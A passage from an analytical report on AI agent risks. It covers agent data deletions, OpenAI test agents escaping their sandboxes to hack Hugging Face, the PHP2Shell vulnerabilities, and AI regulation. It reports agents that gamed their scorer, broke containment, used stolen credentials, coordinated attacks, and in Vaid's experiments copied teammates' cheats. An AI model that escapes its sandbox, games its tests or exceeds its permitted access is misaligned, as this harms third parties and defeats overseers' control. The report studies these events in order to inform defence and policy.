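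Experienced users of Claude Code tend to supervise it by interrupting it, but both deletions happened too fast for that. In one, the agent deleted 480 files a second, so a user who needed ten seconds to notice and stop it would have lost 4,800 files. At PocketOS, a single command did all the damage, so interrupting the agent afterward would not have helped. Only a check before the action, or a backup the agent cannot access, helps with mistakes like these.

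Agents can also harm people who never chose to use them. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that is said to have removed somebody from a waiting list. The harm was trivial and the story is only a report, but the person who lost a place had no say in what the agent could do.

Safety tests like those in ShellBench, if run before release, can show that agents sometimes overstep, but no test of a model can predict which companies will keep their backups where an agent can delete them. The September deletion came five months after the widely reported one at PocketOS, which is weak evidence that small accidents don't lead to lasting defences. The evidence is weak because people were also using agents more, and because Railway's fix protected only Railway's customers.

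### The Hugging Face intrusion

The most serious case happened during OpenAI's testing. In July 2026 the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn known software flaws into working attacks. It ran the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The broadcaster KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company.

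OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a second account, by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had improvised a message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent organised much of the work by assigning tasks to others. Some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, and the group used the results to get further than any single agent could have.

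OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents' aim was to cheat on the test, and Hugging Face was a means to that. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important without a note.

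*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents carried out about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, including two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. They also accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used four accounts on other companies' services.

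Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

#### Which models did it?

OpenAI attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it never intended to release. The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents.

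GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI began a limited preview of Sol on 26 June (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and opened it to the public on 9 July (Android Authority, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*, 2026). The agents entered Hugging Face's main systems two days later. But the version of Sol in the test had fewer safeguards than the one customers could use.

The Hugging Face intrusion is therefore poor evidence that models already on the market are enough to cause this kind of harm. One Sol agent repeated an attack that the research model's agents had worked out, and others copied small amounts of private data, but Sol's attempt to get wider access failed. Sol's agents could also use stolen passwords from the message board, so their record doesn't show what they would have managed alone. OpenAI would have to run each model separately in the same environment to find out.

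New training contributed. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents had increasingly explored systems outside their tasks. Training had sometimes rewarded them for this, because an agent that found a forbidden shortcut could still get the right answer.

OpenAI's test setup also contributed. All the agents shared an internal service for downloading software, which they used to exchange messages and reach the internet. OpenAI let some of them work for much longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join the message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

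After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked systems outside their task when run with the scaffold and instructions that Codex customers get. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be less than 1 per cent of that in the plainer research set-up. This is some of the strongest evidence so far that a scaffold can change how dangerous a model is, though it comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe. A hundredfold reduction might also protect less than it seems to. Applied to the 700 attackers, it would have left about seven, any of which could have shared what it found with other agents.

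#### Would testing have caught it?

In one sense, testing had already identified the risk, because OpenAI was treating Sol as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its own safety policy before the preview. But the harm occurred during a test, so a requirement to test before release couldn't have prevented it. The protection had to be in place before OpenAI ran the model at all.

OpenAI's staff had also seen signs of trouble. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they took the shared software service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. They resumed the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents began getting onto the internet the next day. OpenAI accepts that some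 of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

On 19 July, after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this episode. In August OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

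#### What California alleges

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked other targets, including foreign government databases that hold health information. Bonta still has to prove these claims. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

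An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California and OpenAI agree on much of what happened. California alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warnings for six weeks, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026), and OpenAI's timeline puts the first warning about six weeks before the agents escaped. They disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and whether its public statements were honest. They also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. Bonta says OpenAI claims it found out only after hearing about the attack from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July, three days after Hugging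 Face had announced the intrusion.

### Agents in groups

The Hugging Face agents shared their methods for cheating, and a study published in November suggests that agents readily pick up such methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

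Seven per cent of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Sol, cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work. Among those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

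A fault that is rare in single agents can therefore become normal in a team. If each of 16 agents has an independent 7 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69 per cent.

If an automatic check then accepts that cheat and the other agents see it, most of them will probably copy it. An evaluator who tested the same model one agent at a time would see only the 7 per cent.

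In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 34 per cent of the agents that saw one in the record still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations, and both have some support. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, since they copied the same cheat much more often when the record labelled it accepted. The record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. If the second explanation matters most, a company would have to hide rejected work from other agents as well as reject it.

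Cheating also spread without a label showing that anyone had accepted it. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent set to cheat, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents held the share of cheaters to 12 per cent. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

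Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the results may not carry over to other work. Cheating also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid's results are good evidence for part (a) of the two-part test for deployment risk, because connecting agents changed their behaviour while the model stayed fixed. They are weaker evidence for part (b), because better training of new models may remove much of the problem.

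### What incident counts can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, and it is tempting to read a rising count as a rising danger. But the count depends on three things:

reported incidents = agent actions × harm per action × share of harms reported.

Reports of harm from AI agents could triple in a year without each action becoming any less safe, if people used agents twice as much and reported one and a half times as large a share of the harms. Waymo can publish injury crashes per mile because it knows how far its cars have driven, but nobody has a count of everything agents do, so nobody can calculate an overall rate of harm per action.

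The share of harms that people report is also unknown and may be low. According to the California complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. OpenAI was monitoring its agents, however imperfectly, whereas a small business may never find out that its agent has leaked a password.

Some incidents also get more coverage because they make better stories. In both deletion cases the agent wrote an apology or confession, which went into the headlines. An agent that corrupted a few hundred records unnoticed would be less likely to make the news, though it might do more damage because nobody would know to restore a backup.

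Counts from AI companies have a different bias, because they depend on how hard each company looks for misuse. A catalogue of security reports lists 37 labels for hacking groups and other misusers under Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse. Anthropic's earlier report on the espionage campaign covered one group. The difference doesn't measure growth in misuse, because the earlier report was about a single case and Anthropic expanded its detection afterwards.

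Database entries can also be out of date or misleading. The OECD runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) is dated 20 July and doesn't mention OpenAI, which came forward the next day. The monitor's PocketOS entry records significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data. A researcher who used these summaries to rank companies or estimate damage would get both cases wrong.

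Incident databases are more useful for showing what kinds of failure happen than for measuring trends. Two deletions that nobody could have interrupted are enough reason for other companies to check where their backups are, even if such incidents aren't becoming more common.

### Model, tool or access?

| Case | Main source of the harm | Could a test before release have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
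| Espionage campaign | A mix: criminals' own framework and a capable model already on release | Partly, if testers had tried similar lies |
| PocketOS deletion | Access, made worse by the model's bad guess | Probably not |
| 48,000 deleted files | Probably access, but the cause is unclear | Probably not |
| Gym waiting list | Unclear | Unclear |
| Hugging Face intrusion | A mix: a new research model, a weak test environment and hundreds of connected agents | No, because it happened during testing |

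The tool was not the main cause of any of these cases, though it was the main cause of the harm from OpenClaw's malicious add-ons, described earlier. The model was never the only cause either. Even the research model that attacked Hugging Face needed a way out of its sandbox. That model, the only one in the table that was clearly new and unreleased, was involved in the most ambitious attack. The damage from released models was either small or, in the espionage campaign, depended on skilled people who chose the targets.

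The harm in these cases is far below what people usually mean by "catastrophic". California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The accounts of these cases include no deaths or injuries. The Hugging Face intrusion exposed five customer datasets and took a lot of work to investigate, but the platform kept running and its public models appear to be intact.

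Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators METR sent to OpenAI, nevertheless calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which she wrote in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence. There is a good case for that view, because the agents gained administrator-level access at a company whose files many other developers use. The damage stayed small partly because the agents were only trying to pass a test. People could give similar agents a more harmful goal, and OpenAI expects attackers to start using groups of agents in this way soon.

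The lack of a catastrophe so far is only mildly reassuring about rare events. In the earlier invented example, a fault shared by all agents had a one in a thousand chance of striking on any given day. The chance of two years passing without it would be 0.999⁷³⁰, or about 48 per cent.

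## Whether defenders can keep up

An agent that can break into computers does little damage if defenders first fix the weaknesses it would exploit. They must notice each weakness, write a fix and install it on every machine before attackers turn the agent's new ability into a working attack. The danger of fast deployment therefore depends on how quickly attackers work compared with defenders, and better agents can speed up both.

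Suppose a new scaffold lets existing models find a flaw in software that a hospital uses. Attackers have a working attack after 20 days. The software's maintainers release a fix after 8 days, and the hospital takes another 30 to install it. The table compares this case with two others in which better agents halve some of these times. All the numbers are invented.

| | Attack ready | Fix released | Hospital protected | Days exposed |
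|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Day 20 | Day 8 | Day 38 | 18 |
| Agents halve every time | Day 10 | Day 4 | Day 19 | 9 |
| Agents halve every time except the hospital's | Day 10 | Day 4 | Day 34 | 24 |

In the last row, the fix comes out four days sooner than at first, but the hospital is exposed for six days longer. It would have to install the fix within six days to avoid any exposure. A quick release can also lead to an earlier attack, because attackers can compare the fixed software with the old version to find the flaw.

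### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites. In 2024 one of its developers noticed signs of a fault in how it manages memory, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by The PHP Foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers. Nobody knew how to attack the fault, and every proposed fix had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many add-ons. PHP's security team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

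On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP through an OpenAI programme. Twelve days later, one of its researchers reported that the fault let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in (remote code execution). OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. The foundation had helped scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year, and it later added an OpenAI tool, Daybreak Red, to check reports. *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026) reports that the August audit, which OpenAI paid for, used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. That model already existed, so finding the attack didn't require a new one. But models had improved a great deal since 2024, and the case doesn't show whether a 2024 model with better tools could have found it.

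The foundation gave the fix privately to large web hosts and planned to publish it on 22 October. According to Riley, Amazon's honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) detected the first known attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server.

On 20 October the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after it deleted the original. The foundation brought the release forward by a day. PHP's security team then warned the public to prepare for the release at 14:00 UTC on 21 October. The team reserved the right to publish sooner if details leaked, according to a quote in *Critical PHP Security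 Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (Redmond, 2026).

Early on 21 October, Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, published it before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) replies that those reports are not credible. Amazon's record from 17 October gives Lorenc's concern some support, but publishing early also let attackers study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it.

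PHP's maintainers published emergency fixes that day for two related flaws, soon called PHP2Shell. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had seen thousands of attempted attacks in the previous 10 hours. It saw tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by late that night. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to theirs.

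Few of the attempts seem to have succeeded. By 22 October the security company Defiant had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes and found no confirmed break-in among the 5 million WordPress sites it protects. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers by 26 October, but nobody had reported mass exploitation.

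Reports of victims followed within days. On 29 October, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks. Dream, another security company, said a suspected Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government. The group needed a second flaw, in Linux, to take full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the attack as AI-assisted. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), a European government body also lost password data and the secrets behind its two-step logins in an attack with signs of agent use. Like the espionage campaign run with Claude Code, these attacks had a few valuable targets, so they could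 do serious harm without mass exploitation.

### Good defence or good luck?

In December, Irei asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction. We can't tell from the small number of known victims, because a successful defence and an exaggerated threat would both have led to few victims.

There is evidence that the defence helped. WordPress.com, a large host, told customers on release day that it had already protected their sites (Stewart, 2026, *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*). Whittaker (2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*) had expected a wave of mass hacking, and credits the private distribution of fixes to the biggest hosts with helping to prevent one.

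But he also thinks defenders were lucky, since the flaws were hard to exploit. The security writer Adrian Sanabria noted in the second week that the public attack code didn't seem to work. Calif and another firm, Trail of Bits, apparently had working versions and kept them private. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the leak on 20 October could have given attackers a day's head start on everyone outside the private group.

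### How quickly attackers and owners moved

PHP's maintainers released a public fix 71 days after Calif's report. The first known attack attempt came on day 67. New attack code appeared within hours of the fix.

Many organisations allow themselves 7 or 30 days to install fixes for critical flaws in systems connected to the internet. Amazon argues that attackers now move faster than that and that owners should respond within hours. An organisation that took seven days would have finished on 28 October, at least two days after attackers first broke into decoys, and one that took 30 days would have finished on 20 November. The US government gave its own agencies only days to install the fixes once it had added the flaws to its list of those known to be exploited.

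Many owners could not have acted within hours, however. System operators spent release day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check whether it had installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

Others had no fix to install, because PHP's maintainers no longer update versions older than 8.2. Greig cites a scan by VirusTotal that found at least 758,000 internet addresses running unsupported versions and only 85,000 running the newest releases available before the emergency fixes. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of all vulnerable PHP systems might never receive a fix. On 30 October, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) put the number of potentially affected installations at over 22.6 million, whereas VirusTotal had found 5.1 million addresses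 running PHP. The two totals measure different things, and neither is the number of systems an attacker could have broken into.

Even an owner who installed every update immediately would have been exposed for weeks. Another RCE flaw became public on 23 October, two days after the first fixes (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). The updates expected to fix it arrived 27 days later, on 19 November. They covered seven critical flaws, one of which existed because an October fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days after that, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the original attack path.

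These delays make me-too fixes of process look less important than the number of people available to do the work.

PHP's security team now decides by majority instead of consensus. That rule might have prevented the stalemate of 2024, but deciding faster doesn't give the team more engineers to write and test fixes.

### What the same tools give defenders

Auditors using AI tools warned PHP's maintainers more than nine weeks before the first known attack attempt. The maintainers also use AI to check reports and group those with the same cause.

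AI has also added to the PHP security team's work. Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 flaws and dealt with more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A person still makes every decision and works on every fix. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. If agents double the number of reports and the team stays the same size, it may take longer to read a report of a real flaw.

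Defenders would gain more from removing whole classes of flaw before attackers look for them. One way to do this is formal verification. An engineer states a property mathematically, such as "this program never reads memory it has already released", and writes a proof that the code has it. A separate program then checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input its statement includes, not only the inputs somebody thought to test.

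Such proofs used to take too much expert labor to be practical for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. Attackers gain nothing comparable from the same ability, since a proof that a library is safe doesn't help anyone break into it.

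However, a proof guarantees only a specific property under specific conditions. One of the results shows that test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. An attacker could still use a larger input or steal a password. This kind of proof is relevant to the PHP flaws, which were memory errors. But PHP's developers had seen signs of the main fault two years earlier and were stuck on how to fix it without breaking other people's software, a problem that a proof wouldn't have solved.

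### Why success in software may not carry over

Websites are among the easier things to defend because one large host can protect millions of them in a day. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old home routers, storage devices and office equipment. He considers these low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over the internet. But their makers may have stopped issuing updates, and their owners may not know they contain PHP. However quickly an agent can write a fix, replacing these devices takes money and someone on site to do the work.

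In biology, physical steps slow defenders down. A vaccine against a new pathogen has to go through trials, be manufactured, and then be given to people one at a time. Attackers face slow laboratory work as well, so agents that speed up only planning might not help them much. But once a pathogen is spreading, it can keep spreading without further work by the attacker, while defenders are just starting theirs. Measures that don't depend on knowing the pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air, avoid part of this delay if they are already in place.

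Institutions can be slow to respond even when the technical fix is easy. A bank that learns of a new kind of AI-assisted fraud may need to change its identity checks, retrain staff and make sure customers without smartphones can still reach their money. The claim that early release builds defences is stronger where one organisation can fix a problem for everybody, as WordPress.com could for its customers, than where thousands must each act.

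### What would settle the question

One useful test is whether the time to install fixes is falling by as many days as the time to attack. Comparing percentages instead would make the defenders' task look harder than it is. In the hospital example, an attack that arrives 10 days sooner is 50 per cent faster, but the hospital needs protection only 10 days sooner to keep its exposure the same, which is a 26 per cent improvement.

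Average patching times would also mislead, because they leave out machines that nobody ever patches, which could be half of all machines if Cisco's researchers are right about PHP. A better measure is the share of machines still vulnerable on the day of the first successful attack. Researchers could track it every quarter for a large sample of critical flaws, with separate figures for websites, firewalls and old equipment. The sample should include flaws that never made the news, since the publicity around PHP2Shell probably made owners act faster than usual.

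If that share fell for several years while agents improved, defenders would be keeping up, even if attacks also came sooner. If it fell for websites but rose for hospital equipment, the average could still fall while attackers moved to hospitals.

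## Whether rules aimed at new models reach deployed agents

Defenders would have more time to fix their systems if someone were required to restrict a dangerous agent as soon as it appeared. Most laws on advanced AI put duties on the company that trains a model, and many of those duties apply only when it releases one. When an outsider builds a better scaffold for an old model, nobody trains or releases a model, so a law covers the change only if something other than training or release triggers its duties. The table compares the EU's main rules, California's 2025 law, three proposals before the US Congress and the companies' own policies.

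| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What triggers its duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Published; following it is voluntary | Training compute, then release, then changes in what the model can do or how people use it |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Postponed | Use for a listed purpose, such as hiring |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Training compute, then a release or a serious incident |
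| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Training compute, then a release, a serious incident or an imminent catastrophe |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Use inside the company or release |
| Company safety frameworks | Company policy | The result of a capability test |

### A new scaffold for an old model

To see how existing rules would apply, suppose that in June 2026 a large AI company releases a model that broke into a copy of a hospital's network in 5 per cent of test attempts. In December, a three-person firm publishes a free scaffold for security testing, and with it the same model succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The AI company runs the model on its own servers and sells access in Europe and the United States.

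The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering it. The Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. The chapter applies to model developers and not to AI systems, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* also explains, so the three-person firm has no duties under it.

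If the AI company has signed the code, it should have tested the model before release with scaffolds, tools and inference compute at least as good as those the relevant attackers could assemble. It should also have left a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that underestimated the model's capabilities, similar to the buffer Davidson and colleagues proposed. After release, it has to keep monitoring the model. The code suggests watching software repositories, forums and public leaderboards, where a free scaffold would probably appear.

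The company must also update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think its case for releasing the model no longer holds. The code's examples of such reasons include access to additional tools and changes in how people build the model into other systems. If the risk has become unacceptable, the company must add safeguards and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw the model.

The code therefore applies to the new scaffold, but perhaps too slowly. A company that changes its own model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change, but if an outsider makes the change, the company only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time" after finding out. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and the company has five more to share the finished update. If the company noticed the scaffold after three days and began testing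 at once, the AI Office might get the update 38 calendar days after the scaffold came out. By comparison, OpenClaw's exposed installations grew about twentyfold in under a week.

The company could restrict access sooner. It also has to report a serious cyberattack involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role, but that report comes after the attack.

If the company overlooks the scaffold, the AI Office may overlook it too. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter warned in 2025 that no one at the office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development. They asked for a foresight unit and 100 safety staff. They had written the chapter with 5 to 15 companies in mind, and cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

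Another part of the AI Act regulates systems by their purpose, so it can cover a new agent built on an old model. But an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A general security-testing scaffold probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

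### What California and Congress would do

California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. The largest developers must also review their safety frameworks every year. If an outside firm builds a scaffold around an existing model, that probably doesn't count as the developer deploying a modified model, so the developer wouldn't have to publish a new report. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state laws tie incident reports to actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The developer might therefore not consider the scaffold until its next yearly review, unless someone caused serious harm with it first.

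Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out the law will affect AI rules elsewhere in the United States and abroad. One such choice could be how the state interprets "substantially modified".

The three proposals in Congress would give the federal government more power over models already in use. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models.

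The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training and any substantial modification. The bill's duties grow with a developer's size, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would need a yearly audit, and those that have spent $10 billion would need a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously. The scaffold's makers have trained no such model, so the bill would place no duties on them.

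But the bill would let the Commerce Secretary order the AI company to restrict its old model if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with new evidence. This power would cover the example even if the company hadn't trained or released anything new. However, the bill sets about the same threshold for a catastrophe as California's law, and all the harm must come from a single incident. A scaffold that helped criminals attack hospitals one at a time might never meet that threshold.

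Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version would have overridden state laws such as SB 53, but Hashim and colleagues report that none of the current proposals overrides stronger state laws. The revised bill also sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In the example, regulators would have made that decision in June, based on the scaffolds available then. Unless they reopened the decision, the approval would be out of date by December.

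The SAFE AI Act would put government testers inside AI companies to examine models before the companies use or release them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. If a hospital were using an agent to test its own network and the agent broke into a neighbouring hospital's, the model's developer could have to pay. It is less clear whether the developer would be liable if a criminal ordered the break-in, because the criminal would have intended it even though the developer didn't.

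The government could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors are still seeking advice on the text, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Voluntary audits and company policies

For now, the federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that six companies signed a White House commitment in September to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, and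 Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) gives January dates for control standards and board reviews. A permanent auditor could ask in December about the scaffold built around an existing model, whereas a review of new models would have ended months earlier.

The companies' own safety frameworks matter more as lawmakers build on them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules that require developers to publish and follow such frameworks. In the example, the AI company would have to retest its old model to discover that it had crossed a threshold in the company's framework. Goemans and colleagues note that most such testing still happens before release, although the EU code and other recent rules are starting to change this.

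### Rules for more than the model

Goemans and colleagues would keep model-level governance but change how developers test. Since nobody can try every scaffold, they suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. The EU code already takes a similar approach to model theft. One of its standard attackers is a group with the skills of about ten professionals, several months to work and up to €1 million to spend.

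Developers would then repeat their tests whenever a better technique appeared, and work with outside testers and national security agencies to find techniques they had missed. They would also forecast how much more people could get out of each model. Goemans and colleagues expect forecasting to work best for inference compute, where researchers have found fairly regular trends. Scaffolds are harder to forecast, because a forecast based on trends would miss a jump like the one from 5 to 60 per cent.

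They also propose rules for other parts of the chain. System governance would put duties on firms whose products make a model much more capable, so the three-person firm might have to test its scaffold before publishing it. Goemans and colleagues admit that regulators would struggle to find these few firms among a huge number of harmless ones. Several of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which could benefit if responsibility moved from model developers to their customers. However, the researchers still expect developers to test models with standard scaffolds.

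Entity governance covers how a whole organisation manages risk, for example through safety committees, channels for reporting problems or a licence to operate. It would suit the large AI company better than the three-person firm. It can do little about open-weight models, may favour established companies, and could become a formality.

Agent governance would limit what agents can access, give them identifiers and set rules for how they communicate. Goemans and colleagues also want more tests of agents in groups, because testing a model by itself can't show whether several copies would collude. In Vaid's experiments, a rare form of cheating spread through teams, which supports the case for group tests.

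Under cloud governance, companies that rent out computing power would check their customers' identities or look for signs of misuse. One warning sign isn't enough. Suppose that 100 of a million computing jobs are malicious, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of these but also 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag 90 malicious jobs and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. Counting only the jobs that a second, independent detector of equal accuracy also flagged would leave 81 malicious jobs and about 100 innocent ones.

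Goemans and colleagues therefore favour combining signals, such as suspicious content and a sudden rise in computing use. In practice these signals wouldn't be fully independent, because a legitimate security company would set off both. The researchers would therefore also check whether a verified customer had a good reason for the work. They accept that privacy law, customer contracts and cost could still make the idea unworkable.

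Finally, they want societies to become more resilient, since none of these rules will stop everything. The US government's AI Action Plan, for instance, requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders carefully. For the hospital, resilience would mean prompt security updates and backups that an intruder can't reach.

Critics may say that so many new rules would be premature, overstretch regulators and create a confusing patchwork. Goemans and colleagues concede that some of their ideas may never work, but argue that governments will be unprepared if they wait for model-level rules to fail. Their argument is a good reason to study all the proposals, but not to enact them all. Retesting after release looks the most practical, because developers already have the staff and the tests, and companies that follow the EU code have agreed to much of it.

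### Would a moratorium on data centres be enough?

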